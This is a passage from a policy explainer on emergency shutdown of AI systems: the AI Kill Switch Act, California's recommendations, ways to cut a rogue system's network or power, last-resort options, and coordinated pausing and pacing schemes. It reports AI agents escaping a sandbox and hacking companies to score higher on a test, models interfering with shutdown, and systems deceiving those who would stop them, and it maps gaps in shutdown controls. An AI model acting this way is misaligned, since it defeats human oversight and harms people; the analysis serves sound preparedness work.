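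A complete shutdown would often be excessive, so the Act also describes milder steps. A company might slow the system down, limit how many people can use it, reduce its compute or disable one of its abilities. It might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version. A model that had started breaking into computers could lose its internet connection but continue to summarise notes for a hospital. The sponsors said in their announcement that the Act would establish this graduated framework, but under the text the Secretary only has to consider requiring it. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

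The government's power to give orders would begin as soon as the Act became law, so a company could receive an order before it was required to be able to carry it out. Companies could have to meet binding rules after 90 days, but the government would have until day 180 to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down.

### From the incident to the courtroom

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident", such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, had already happened. Before deciding, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident.

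| Step | Deadline in the Act |
|---|---|
| Company reports the incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Secretary gives an order | None |
| Company preserves the weights and logs, warns users and confirms that it has obeyed | As soon as practicable |
| Government checks that the company has obeyed | None |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
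| Company asks a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |

Fifteen days is far too long to wait for news of an emergency. Over a one-gigabit connection, somebody could copy a terabyte of weights about 160 times in that time. A company worried about its reputation could stay silent for two weeks without breaking the reporting rule, and the Secretary would have no basis for an order. A company that wanted help would presumably call sooner, and the government might hear from the victims of an attack.

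Preserving the weights would help investigators work out what went wrong, but the Act has no rules on how securely the company must store them or when it may restart the model. The government would have to verify compliance through audits, inspections, remote data or other forensic work. These methods could show that the company's own servers had stopped, but proving that no copy was running elsewhere would be much harder.

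A request to reconsider would not suspend the order. If the company and the Secretary both took all the time they are allowed, the system would be off for a week before the company got an answer. A mistaken order could therefore be very expensive, and the Act does not provide compensation. The company could ask a court to suspend the order in the meantime, but the judges would have to decide quickly on evidence that might be secret, technical or incomplete.

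### Would the fine make a company obey?

A company that disobeyed an order or failed to carry out the steps that followed it could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Other violations, such as having no shutdown mechanism, could cost up to $2 million a day.

| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Effect of a $20 million daily fine |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | Takes about 15 days' revenue |
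| $7.3 billion | $20 million | Takes one day's revenue |
| $50 billion | $137 million | Takes about 15% of one day's revenue |

The largest fine would quickly ruin a company at the Act's revenue threshold, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could pay it and keep most of that money. Such a company would gain less than its full revenue by disobeying, because running models is expensive and some customers would accept a different model during a shutdown. Even if costs consumed 80% of revenue, though, the company would have about $27 million a day left, which is more than the fine.

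A company would have reasons to obey a shutdown order besides the fine. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that ignored a judge's order could be in contempt of court. A company that refused to shut down would also be publicly defying the government during an emergency. These pressures would probably matter more than the fine to a large American company. A lawsuit would take time, and so would a fine, because the government must first give notice and offer a hearing.

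The Act's exemption for technical defects looks like a more serious weakness. A violation caused by a defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, a company whose kill switch failed in an emergency would owe no penalty if it repaired the switch within a month. Thirty days is reasonable for fixing a faulty report, but allowing the same period for a failed shutdown removes much of the incentive to test the mechanism beforehand. Congress could fix this by excluding shutdown orders from the exemption.

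### Training runs and unreleased models

The four required capabilities mostly concern inference and access, and they do not include stopping a training run. The table below shows how the Act's current definitions would apply once a covered incident has happened.

| Target | Could the Secretary order it to stop? |
|---|---|
| A covered company's popular chatbot | Yes |
| An unreleased model that the same company's staff use | Arguably |
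| The training run for that company's next model | Doubtful |
| A billion-dollar model at a lab with no customers | No |
| A model with public weights, on a large cloud company's service | Yes, if the cloud company earns enough from it |
| A stolen copy on a criminal's computers | No |

The Secretary could try to stretch the power to cover training. An order "may include" the four listed actions, which suggests that others are possible, and one of the milder measures is to change how much compute a system gets. But a new model might not count as covered technology until its development had used more than $100 million of compute. A company told to stop training one model because another had misbehaved would also have good grounds for a legal challenge.

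It is less clear whether the Act's duties extend to unreleased models. The Act defines covered technology by the cost of the computing power behind it, whether or not the public can use it. A company that already qualifies because of its chatbot might therefore also need a shutdown mechanism for its internal models. However, the conditions on outside customers and revenue refer to "such technology", so a court could decide that the duties apply only to the product that meets those conditions. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the Act.

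It would be worth covering models before they are sold, because developers can use them in their own research long before then. A model that escaped control in that period could do a great deal of harm. The Act would not cover a lab that never sold anything, however much it spent, or one that offered its model only for academic or non-commercial use. Aguirre's compute caps and MIRI's training limits avoid this problem because they apply regardless of revenue.

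Each order under the Act would also apply only to the company at issue. Suppose an incident at one developer revealed a flaw that four competitors' models probably shared. The Secretary could stop the first model but, even within the United States, would have to wait for an incident at each of the other companies before giving them orders. ControlAI's early plan for an international switch would have shut down similar models together.

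The bill has broad support partly because it leaves frontier development alone. ControlAI backs it, but so do people who want AI to advance. Moran says AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that backs the bill, thinks reliable shutdown controls would help American companies advance faster.

### Other federal proposals

Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring this kind of shutdown capability. The poll suggests that the basic idea is popular, but it cannot show how voters would weigh the downsides of a real shutdown. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

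A second House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline on 19 November. The Act would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That wording could let officials act before any harm occurs, whereas the Kill Switch Act generally does not let them act on risk alone. It also leaves more to their judgement, at least until the sponsors publish a full text.

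The updated FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, would create an Office of AI Security and require companies to report more kinds of incidents, including deception by a model. Bureau of AI says the bill would also add fines for near misses. Better reporting would help with the detection problems that RAND describes, whichever law gave the government the power to order a shutdown.

Both proposals would also allow state laws. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states could exceed. A developer might then face shutdown orders from two governments, so the final texts would need to specify what happens if one orders a system off while the other wants it to keep running.

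### California's order and recommendations

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that included an AI kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 revived parts of that bill. The order did not require a kill switch but asked experts to consider one, along with independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

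Five days later Newsom named four advisers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). They were Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier proposed the national model registry; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted them and California's emergency services office for a report released on 18 November.

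The report recommends giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
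|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order? | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| When? | After a covered incident | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act |
| Must a company show in advance that its switch works? | Not in the text; federal rules could require it | Yes |
| How soon must it report a serious incident? | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Does it cover development? | No explicit power over training | Independent tests during training; limits on AI that designs AI |

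The demonstration and the shorter reporting deadline would correct two of the federal bill's main weaknesses. The 48-hour deadline would replace California's limit of 15 days. A company that discovered an incident on a Monday morning would have to report it by Wednesday morning, when it might still be possible to contain it.

The recommendations would also let California cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such a cap is closer to pacing development than to shutting it down. Developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research. Officials would need that figure to enforce a cap, but they would also have to decide how much human involvement keeps a project from counting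 as recursive self-improvement.

State-licensed independent auditors would do much of the checking. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess, according to Lost Coast Outpost. California might therefore assign auditors itself instead of letting companies choose. That seems important for a shutdown test, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to accept an easy demonstration.

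California is home to several of the largest AI companies, so its officials can give orders directly to the people in charge. But the companies' computers may be in other states or abroad, and a company that refused to cooperate might argue that California had no authority over those computers. State officials would probably need help from other governments to do more than give orders to executives.

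The recommendations are not yet law. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Some supporters want faster action. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on audits of frontier AI, has urged Governor Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

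## Where could a running system be stopped if its developer fails to act?

The federal bill and California's recommendations both depend on an AI company carrying out a shutdown order. The company might refuse, or might not control the computers running the system. A technician standing beside a machine can easily unplug it, but a government first has to find out which building the machine is in, who can turn it off, and whether officials can legally order that person to do so.

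### Who controls each shutdown point

An AI system needs chips, electricity, software and a network connection, and different organisations often control them. Feldgoise and colleagues, the CSET team, call the layers at which someone could stop a system "intervention levels". Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has the technical control to carry out a shutdown there. The owner may not be the developer. For example, if a company runs its model on rented servers, the cloud provider can turn the servers off.

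Measures at every level range from narrow to broad. A network operator could temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections among many. A data centre could disconnect a single chip or the whole building. Broad measures are less likely to miss something, but they interrupt more unrelated work.

If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's access may be enough. But if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) has left its test environment without its operator noticing, organisations that may never have worked together could need to take several broad measures at once to stop it.

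Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from and which measure would stop it with the least disruption. Feldgoise and colleagues add that officials would need to know who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. Officials can collect the contact details in advance, but they may not know where an incident is coming from until it starts.

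### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, puts the possible responses in order, with disconnection from the grid last because it is the least precise and most expensive. In the table, a deployer is a company that puts a model to use, and a colocation data centre is a building where several companies rent space for computers.

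| Step | Action | Who would act | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor unusual activity | Developer or deployer | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system from the network and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a complete list of its accounts |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
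| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel others to cut the facility's network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges; colocation operator | Officials must reach many companies, using legal powers that are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system is using computers abroad |

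Axios reports that AI companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. These efforts fall mostly within the first three steps. The later steps depend on people at other companies, some of whom may never have thought about AI emergencies.

Colgan and colleagues expect grid disconnection to matter only if the earlier steps fail. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, it might have lost control of its own tools, or the people involved might take too long to agree that there is an emergency. A capable system might also cause these failures deliberately, for instance by deceiving the people who would otherwise stop it.

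In the white paper's main example, a developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks the system gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer can't shut the system down, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted model or the machines.

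The AI Kill Switch Act would be little help here, because the firm would probably fall below the Act's revenue threshold and the developer has no switch. Officials would have to turn to the data centre's operator. The operator could switch off the firm's machines alone, so this might be better than cutting the building's power, which could also affect other tenants.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. They suggest that officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard the legal and organisational obstacles. They also assume that the system cannot soon re-establish itself elsewhere. If a system can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

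These assumptions leave a fairly narrow set of cases, and the paper covers only American authority over the places where US frontier models are in use. But such cases seem more likely than a worldwide catastrophe, and a government that can't handle them is unlikely to handle anything worse.

### Why cutting the power would be slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to a runaway system fast enough. They identify five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty locating the system, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

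A finished model is harder to find than the training runs that MIRI wants inspectors to look for, because it could be running at many more sites, which are smaller and less visible than a huge data centre. It could be on a few rented machines in an ordinary office park, where satellite images wouldn't reveal it.

Even if officials knew where the system was running, they would struggle to find a law for shutting it down. Grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). The rules also predate the idea that software in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

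Authority over electricity is also divided. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the federal government regulates transmission and wholesale sales, while states regulate retail sales, local distribution and utilities' duties to provide service. The power a data centre buys from a local utility is therefore mainly a state matter, even if the AI system running there is attacking hospitals in other states.

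Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order the temporary connection of power plants or transmission facilities during a war or an emergency, according to *The President and the Power Grid*. The department has used it to keep the Campbell power plant in Michigan available, although state and federal regulators had already decided that the plant was unnecessary. Cutting power to an AI system would require almost the opposite, an order to disconnect a customer. Government lawyers might try to stretch the section to cover such an order, but it would be better to learn whether a judge agrees before an emergency.

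Colgan and colleagues think that if private companies won't act voluntarily, a court order is the realistic way to stop a running system, and disconnecting it from the power grid is a weak backstop at best. But someone with access to the system's weights could copy them within hours, so even a same-day ruling might come too late to contain them.

Officials would still have some options. The Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models with an export law meant for something else, and a utility might agree to an urgent request to cut off a data centre. Its lawyers would probably want an order first, though, because the utility has a duty to serve its customers and the data centre could sue.

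Even with a perfect law, backup power could keep a data centre running after it lost its grid connection. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which this happened. Two incidents on the PJM grid, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, fit that description. On 22 July 2026, a power line failed and data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power. The resulting 3.8 gigawatt drop in grid demand was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). A Ukrainian news report, *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), compares it to an event on the same grid two years earlier.

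The July incident made lights flicker across the region but caused no blackout, and the grid took more than ten minutes to settle. The New Carlisle site can draw more than a quarter as much power as the grid lost that day. A utility that suddenly disconnected a site of that size would have to avoid causing problems for other customers.

Utilities may also want data centres to run on backup power. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports that a federal order of October 2026 allows a power distributor to direct large customers to do so, which frees up electricity for other customers while the computers keep running. To stop the computers, someone also has to turn off the generators and batteries, and that person usually works for the data centre.

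The operator's cooperation therefore matters more than the utility's. If the operator refuses, officials should try to cut the network connections before the grid supply, since a data centre on backup power can still send out data. Expiring chip licences would work whatever the power source, but they are still mostly at the design stage.

### When a system has already spread

In an appendix to their list of technologies for a halt, Barnett and colleagues suggest four kinds of emergency measure, some of them for systems that have spread beyond one site:

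- **Tracking.** Investigators would look for the hardware that a system is using, for example by tracing its internet address. This could be straightforward if it were in a few data centres and effectively impossible if it were on many personal computers.
- **Limiting spread.** Cloud providers, financial services and online job sites would check who their customers are, or at least that they are human. Security teams would look for weaknesses in advance, and publicity campaigns would urge people not to cooperate with a rogue system.
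- **Last-resort shutdown.** Governments might turn off parts of the power grid, use weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, or attack the system with cyber weapons. Barnett and colleagues list these as subjects for research and are unsure whether any would work.
- **Circuit breakers.** Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would have fail-safe mechanisms, so that a failure caused by AI in one place did not cascade.

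Customer checks and circuit breakers look like the best investments here. They would help against fraud and ordinary accidents even if no AI ever escaped control, and they would already be working when an emergency began. Circuit breakers also fit Gruetzemacher's advice to invest in resilience for cases where nobody can regain control.

Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines the last-resort options in more detail. It assumes that an AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. It considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

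| Measure | Likely effect on the AI | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Could damage electronics and power supplies over a wide area, but the effect on computers in buildings is highly uncertain | Severe damage to power and communications; possible nuclear retaliation |
| Global internet shutdown | Could slow the AI's spread and make its copies harder to coordinate, but would not remove them | Disruption to finance, public safety, industry and the armed forces |
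| AI tools that attack the rogue AI | Could target it more precisely, but the tools are speculative | The tools might themselves cause harm or escape control |

The explosions would produce electromagnetic pulses, which induce high voltages in wires and can destroy connected electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would create a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, excluding Alaska, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

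Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may also offer considerable protection. The pulses could therefore cripple the electricity network people need while leaving some of the AI's hardware intact. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack. Vermeer notes that if officials knew which sites to target, they could cut the power there instead.

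Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has few central points. It has more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything in time would be impossible, although disabling the busiest points could disrupt most traffic.

Governments could also interfere with the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

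Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool for stopping a rogue system. One would copy itself onto the same computers and use up their processing power, while the other would find the rogue system and delete it. These tools might be more likely to work than the other options, partly because governments could give the deleting tool whole data centres to run on. But a tool under tight human control might be too weak to defeat the rogue system, and one with more freedom could become a second emergency. Vermeer suggests that the self-copying tool should ideally have its own kill switch.

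None of the three options looks dependable, and Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis is essential. The estimates are preliminary, and nobody can test the nuclear option under realistic conditions without causing some of the damage. Still, the collateral damage would be large enough to give governments a strong reason to prepare to stop a system while it is in one building.

### What to prepare before an emergency

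A contact list would be the cheapest preparation. For every large data centre, officials could record who can turn off the machines, backup power and network connections, with a telephone number that somebody answers at night. Feldgoise and colleagues tell policymakers to ask who owns each mechanism and how to reach them. RAND's preparedness report recommends written protocols for passing on news of an incident, and the list would fit well in those protocols.

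Officials would also need an inventory of sites. MIRI proposes tracking chips, and RAND's preparedness report proposes tracking compute. For an emergency, the inventory should also include backup power supplies and internet carriers, which a chip registry would not normally record. It would still miss some small sites, because MIRI's draft agreement requires monitoring only above sixteen H100s and a finished model may run on fewer. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check their customers, which could help investigators find a system running on rented machines.

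Legal authority is a bigger gap. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. They diagnose the problem and set out a research agenda, but don't propose a law. The AI Kill Switch Act and California's recommendations would strengthen officials' power over AI companies, but the white paper's example also requires power over a data centre operator that has no part in developing the model. A useful law would let a judge or official order that operator to switch off particular machines within hours. It would also need to specify who pays if the order is mistaken, since an operator that fears a lawsuit has a reason to wait.

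Exercises could expose many of these problems before a real incident. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one in which participants played members of a National Security Council committee responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Vermeer also wants governments to coordinate with partners in advance, so they don't have to rely on drastic action by one country.

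RAND's preparedness report and ControlAI recommend drills for AI companies, but these would not test whether the night manager of a colocation data centre would switch off a customer's machines after a call from an unfamiliar official. An exercise that included the data centre's operator, its internet carriers, the local utility and a judge could test that, and they could hold one without waiting for Congress.

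## What would it take for developers to slow down together?

A company that stops a dangerous model can't be sure that its competitors will stop work on similar ones. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

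Almost three years earlier, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed a way to extend such a pause to the rest of the industry. Under the scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), when one developer discovers a dangerous capability, all the leading developers pause related work.

### Five steps and four versions

The scheme works as follows:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
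2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any that are already in use, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model passes a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one it failed.

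This pause is much narrower than a halt, because work on dissimilar models can continue and the pause ends when developers have dealt with the problem. Its scope depends on which models count as "similar", which Alaga and Schuett leave for others to define. One failed test could stop all frontier development if the term covered every model trained with a comparable amount of compute, but the pause might never apply to a second company if it meant models with the same design and training data. They also leave open how badly a model has to perform to fail.

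The four versions differ mainly in who has the power to enforce the pause.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | Outside auditor | The other developers | Developers together |
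| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | Outside auditor | Regulator | Regulator, with the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, although it is the easiest to start. They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept, because one auditor would apply the same tests to every company and could see whether work had stopped. They want the law to eventually require pausing, so that a democratic government is involved in the decision.

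A company might also trigger a pause dishonestly, to hold back its rivals if it is ahead or to catch up if it is behind. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, which would make it risky to fake a failed test. Neither would help much when a model really does fail but only narrowly, because each company could sincerely prefer the interpretation of the results that suited its position.

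### Competition law and broken promises

Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, whatever their motives. EU law prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, warn that US courts may not accept public safety as a defence.

Alaga and Schuett suggest some ways around the antitrust problem. Each company could promise to pause without discussing it with the others, and an auditor could pass on news of a failed test so that competitors never spoke directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could require its members to promise to pause. Governments could also grant an antitrust exemption, as they have in other industries. Alaga and Schuett advise companies not to retaliate against a developer that refuses to take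 part, but following this advice would remove one of the few ways an industry can discipline its own members.

Enforcement is difficult even if the agreement is legal. A developer can often break a contract and pay the penalty, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. They also suggest that cloud companies write pauses into their terms of service and cut off customers who ignore them. That would put real pressure only on developers that rent their computers rather than own them.

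If developers keep improving their methods on smaller models during the pause, they could make a sudden leap in capabilities when it ends. Safety research might contribute to the leap, because some techniques for making models safer also make them more capable. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the data and compute available for safety work, but this could slow the search for a fix.

The legal problem remained in September 2026. In a document published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers called on frontier labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. Competition lawyers would worry about that joint negotiation. In the same month, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government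 support.

### What the employees' letter asks for

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to provide that kind of support by backing an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the letter. He stresses that the signatories are asking for preparation, not for a slower pace now. Amodei later called for a slowdown itself.

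The request does not specify the tools, a speed or who would decide to use them. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests the political climate may explain it. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few published rules. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

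The letter's vagueness probably helped it attract so many signatures, but it left open what pacing would mean in practice. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody knows, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

### Four ways to pace one country

The AI Futures Project tried to work one out within days of the letter. Lifland and colleagues spent "the better part of a week" on four options for the United States, which they describe as less polished than the group's international plan. They would start with the simplest option and move towards harder ones, choosing either the second or the third.

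The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it is to make companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, so they could keep earning money but could not train anything. They might still prepare data for later training runs, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. Lifland and colleagues think the government could order this today with almost no preparation, and see it as a stopgap.

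The second option would allow companies to do some research. They might have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The rules would also forbid a company to train on customer data or buy data generated by other companies' AI, so that it couldn't use its customers to do research on its behalf.

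A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since much of the work is both. Lifland and colleagues would avoid having to separate them by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then be funding improvements that its competitors could also use. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems. The group would therefore begin with a 5% minimum and raise it only if the arrangement was producing more safety than capability. In their modelling, they assume that some capability leaks out anyway, equivalent to another 5% of compute.

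The third option limits which models companies can use for AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a growing effect as it contributes more. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development should therefore find the limit easier to accept. The public would probably get new models before the companies' own researchers could use them. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research, which Lifland and colleagues think is feasible with practice.

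Under the fourth option, the government would directly cap the chance that each company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, as estimated by several independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that development at full speed would carry a 75% risk, and that the United States could reduce this to 40% without falling behind China. With three frontier companies, they calculate that this works out at roughly 1% per company per month, which they admit is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

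A monthly limit would also have to get stricter if pacing lengthened the dangerous period, as it is meant to, because the risk accumulates. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%, close to the group's figure. Over three years, it would be about 66%.

In August Lifland and colleagues thought a good version of the fourth option would be ideal, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods as well as for going slowly. They also worried that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. By November the group was more sceptical. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies would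 probably carry on, but with official approval. Checking each model before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier, such as the theft of research.

The group now focuses more on limiting compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research on more capable models to 15% of a company's compute. In their example, a company initially uses 64% for this research, so it would have to move about three quarters of that compute to customers, safety research or other uses. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by a year. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider such a cap about as good as restricting the models used for research, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

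### What an international version needs

All four options would apply only to American companies. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated that China would catch up in about six months during a similar pause. By either estimate, slowing only American companies would gain a year or so at most, while the group thinks an agreement with China could gain years and potentially decades.

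*AI 2040: Plan A* is the group's scenario for such an agreement. Several parts of it would have to exist beforehand, or at least be well advanced:

- **Inference-only retrofitting** would change existing data centres so that they could run finished models but not train new ones. Lifland and colleagues consider this the most important thing to prepare. Without it, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its GPUs until inspectors had something better.
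- **Hardware verification** would have to withstand a government that owns the building and can tamper with the machines. One tool is the network tap, a device that copies the data passing between computers so that an inspector can check it.
- **Limits on "dark compute"** would keep the number of chips outside the agreement small. The group wants governments to start on this now.
- **Research transparency** would make all AI research public, which would discourage companies from racing and make cheating easier to notice.
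- **Mutually assured compute destruction** is a response to the danger that countries would build up huge numbers of chips during the agreement and race ahead if it collapsed. As the name implies, a collapse would cost both sides their chips.

The first three overlap heavily with MIRI's draft agreement. Research transparency is nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach, which would ban publishing some research. Publishing everything makes sense if inspectors can see what almost every large cluster is doing, but if many chips are hidden, publishing gives the latest methods to whoever controls those chips.

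Domestic preparation is easier. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government and companies try out a safety minimum of 5% to 20% now, choose and vet auditors in advance, and decide what the auditors would be allowed to see. Companies could also start sharing information about safety incidents and how they use their compute.

### Amodei's waiting period

In the September essay, Amodei says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation for pacing but still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

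According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier. A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could follow a defined procedure to block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It could also block models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept up. The power to block training runs would fill a large gap in the AI Kill Switch Act.

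Amodei's most distinctive proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve later ones. With a 60-day wait, a company that finished such a model on 1 January 2027 could not use it to build a successor until 2 March. Its researchers could use their previous model in the meantime, which limits the effect.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
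|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| One six-week delay to training | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |

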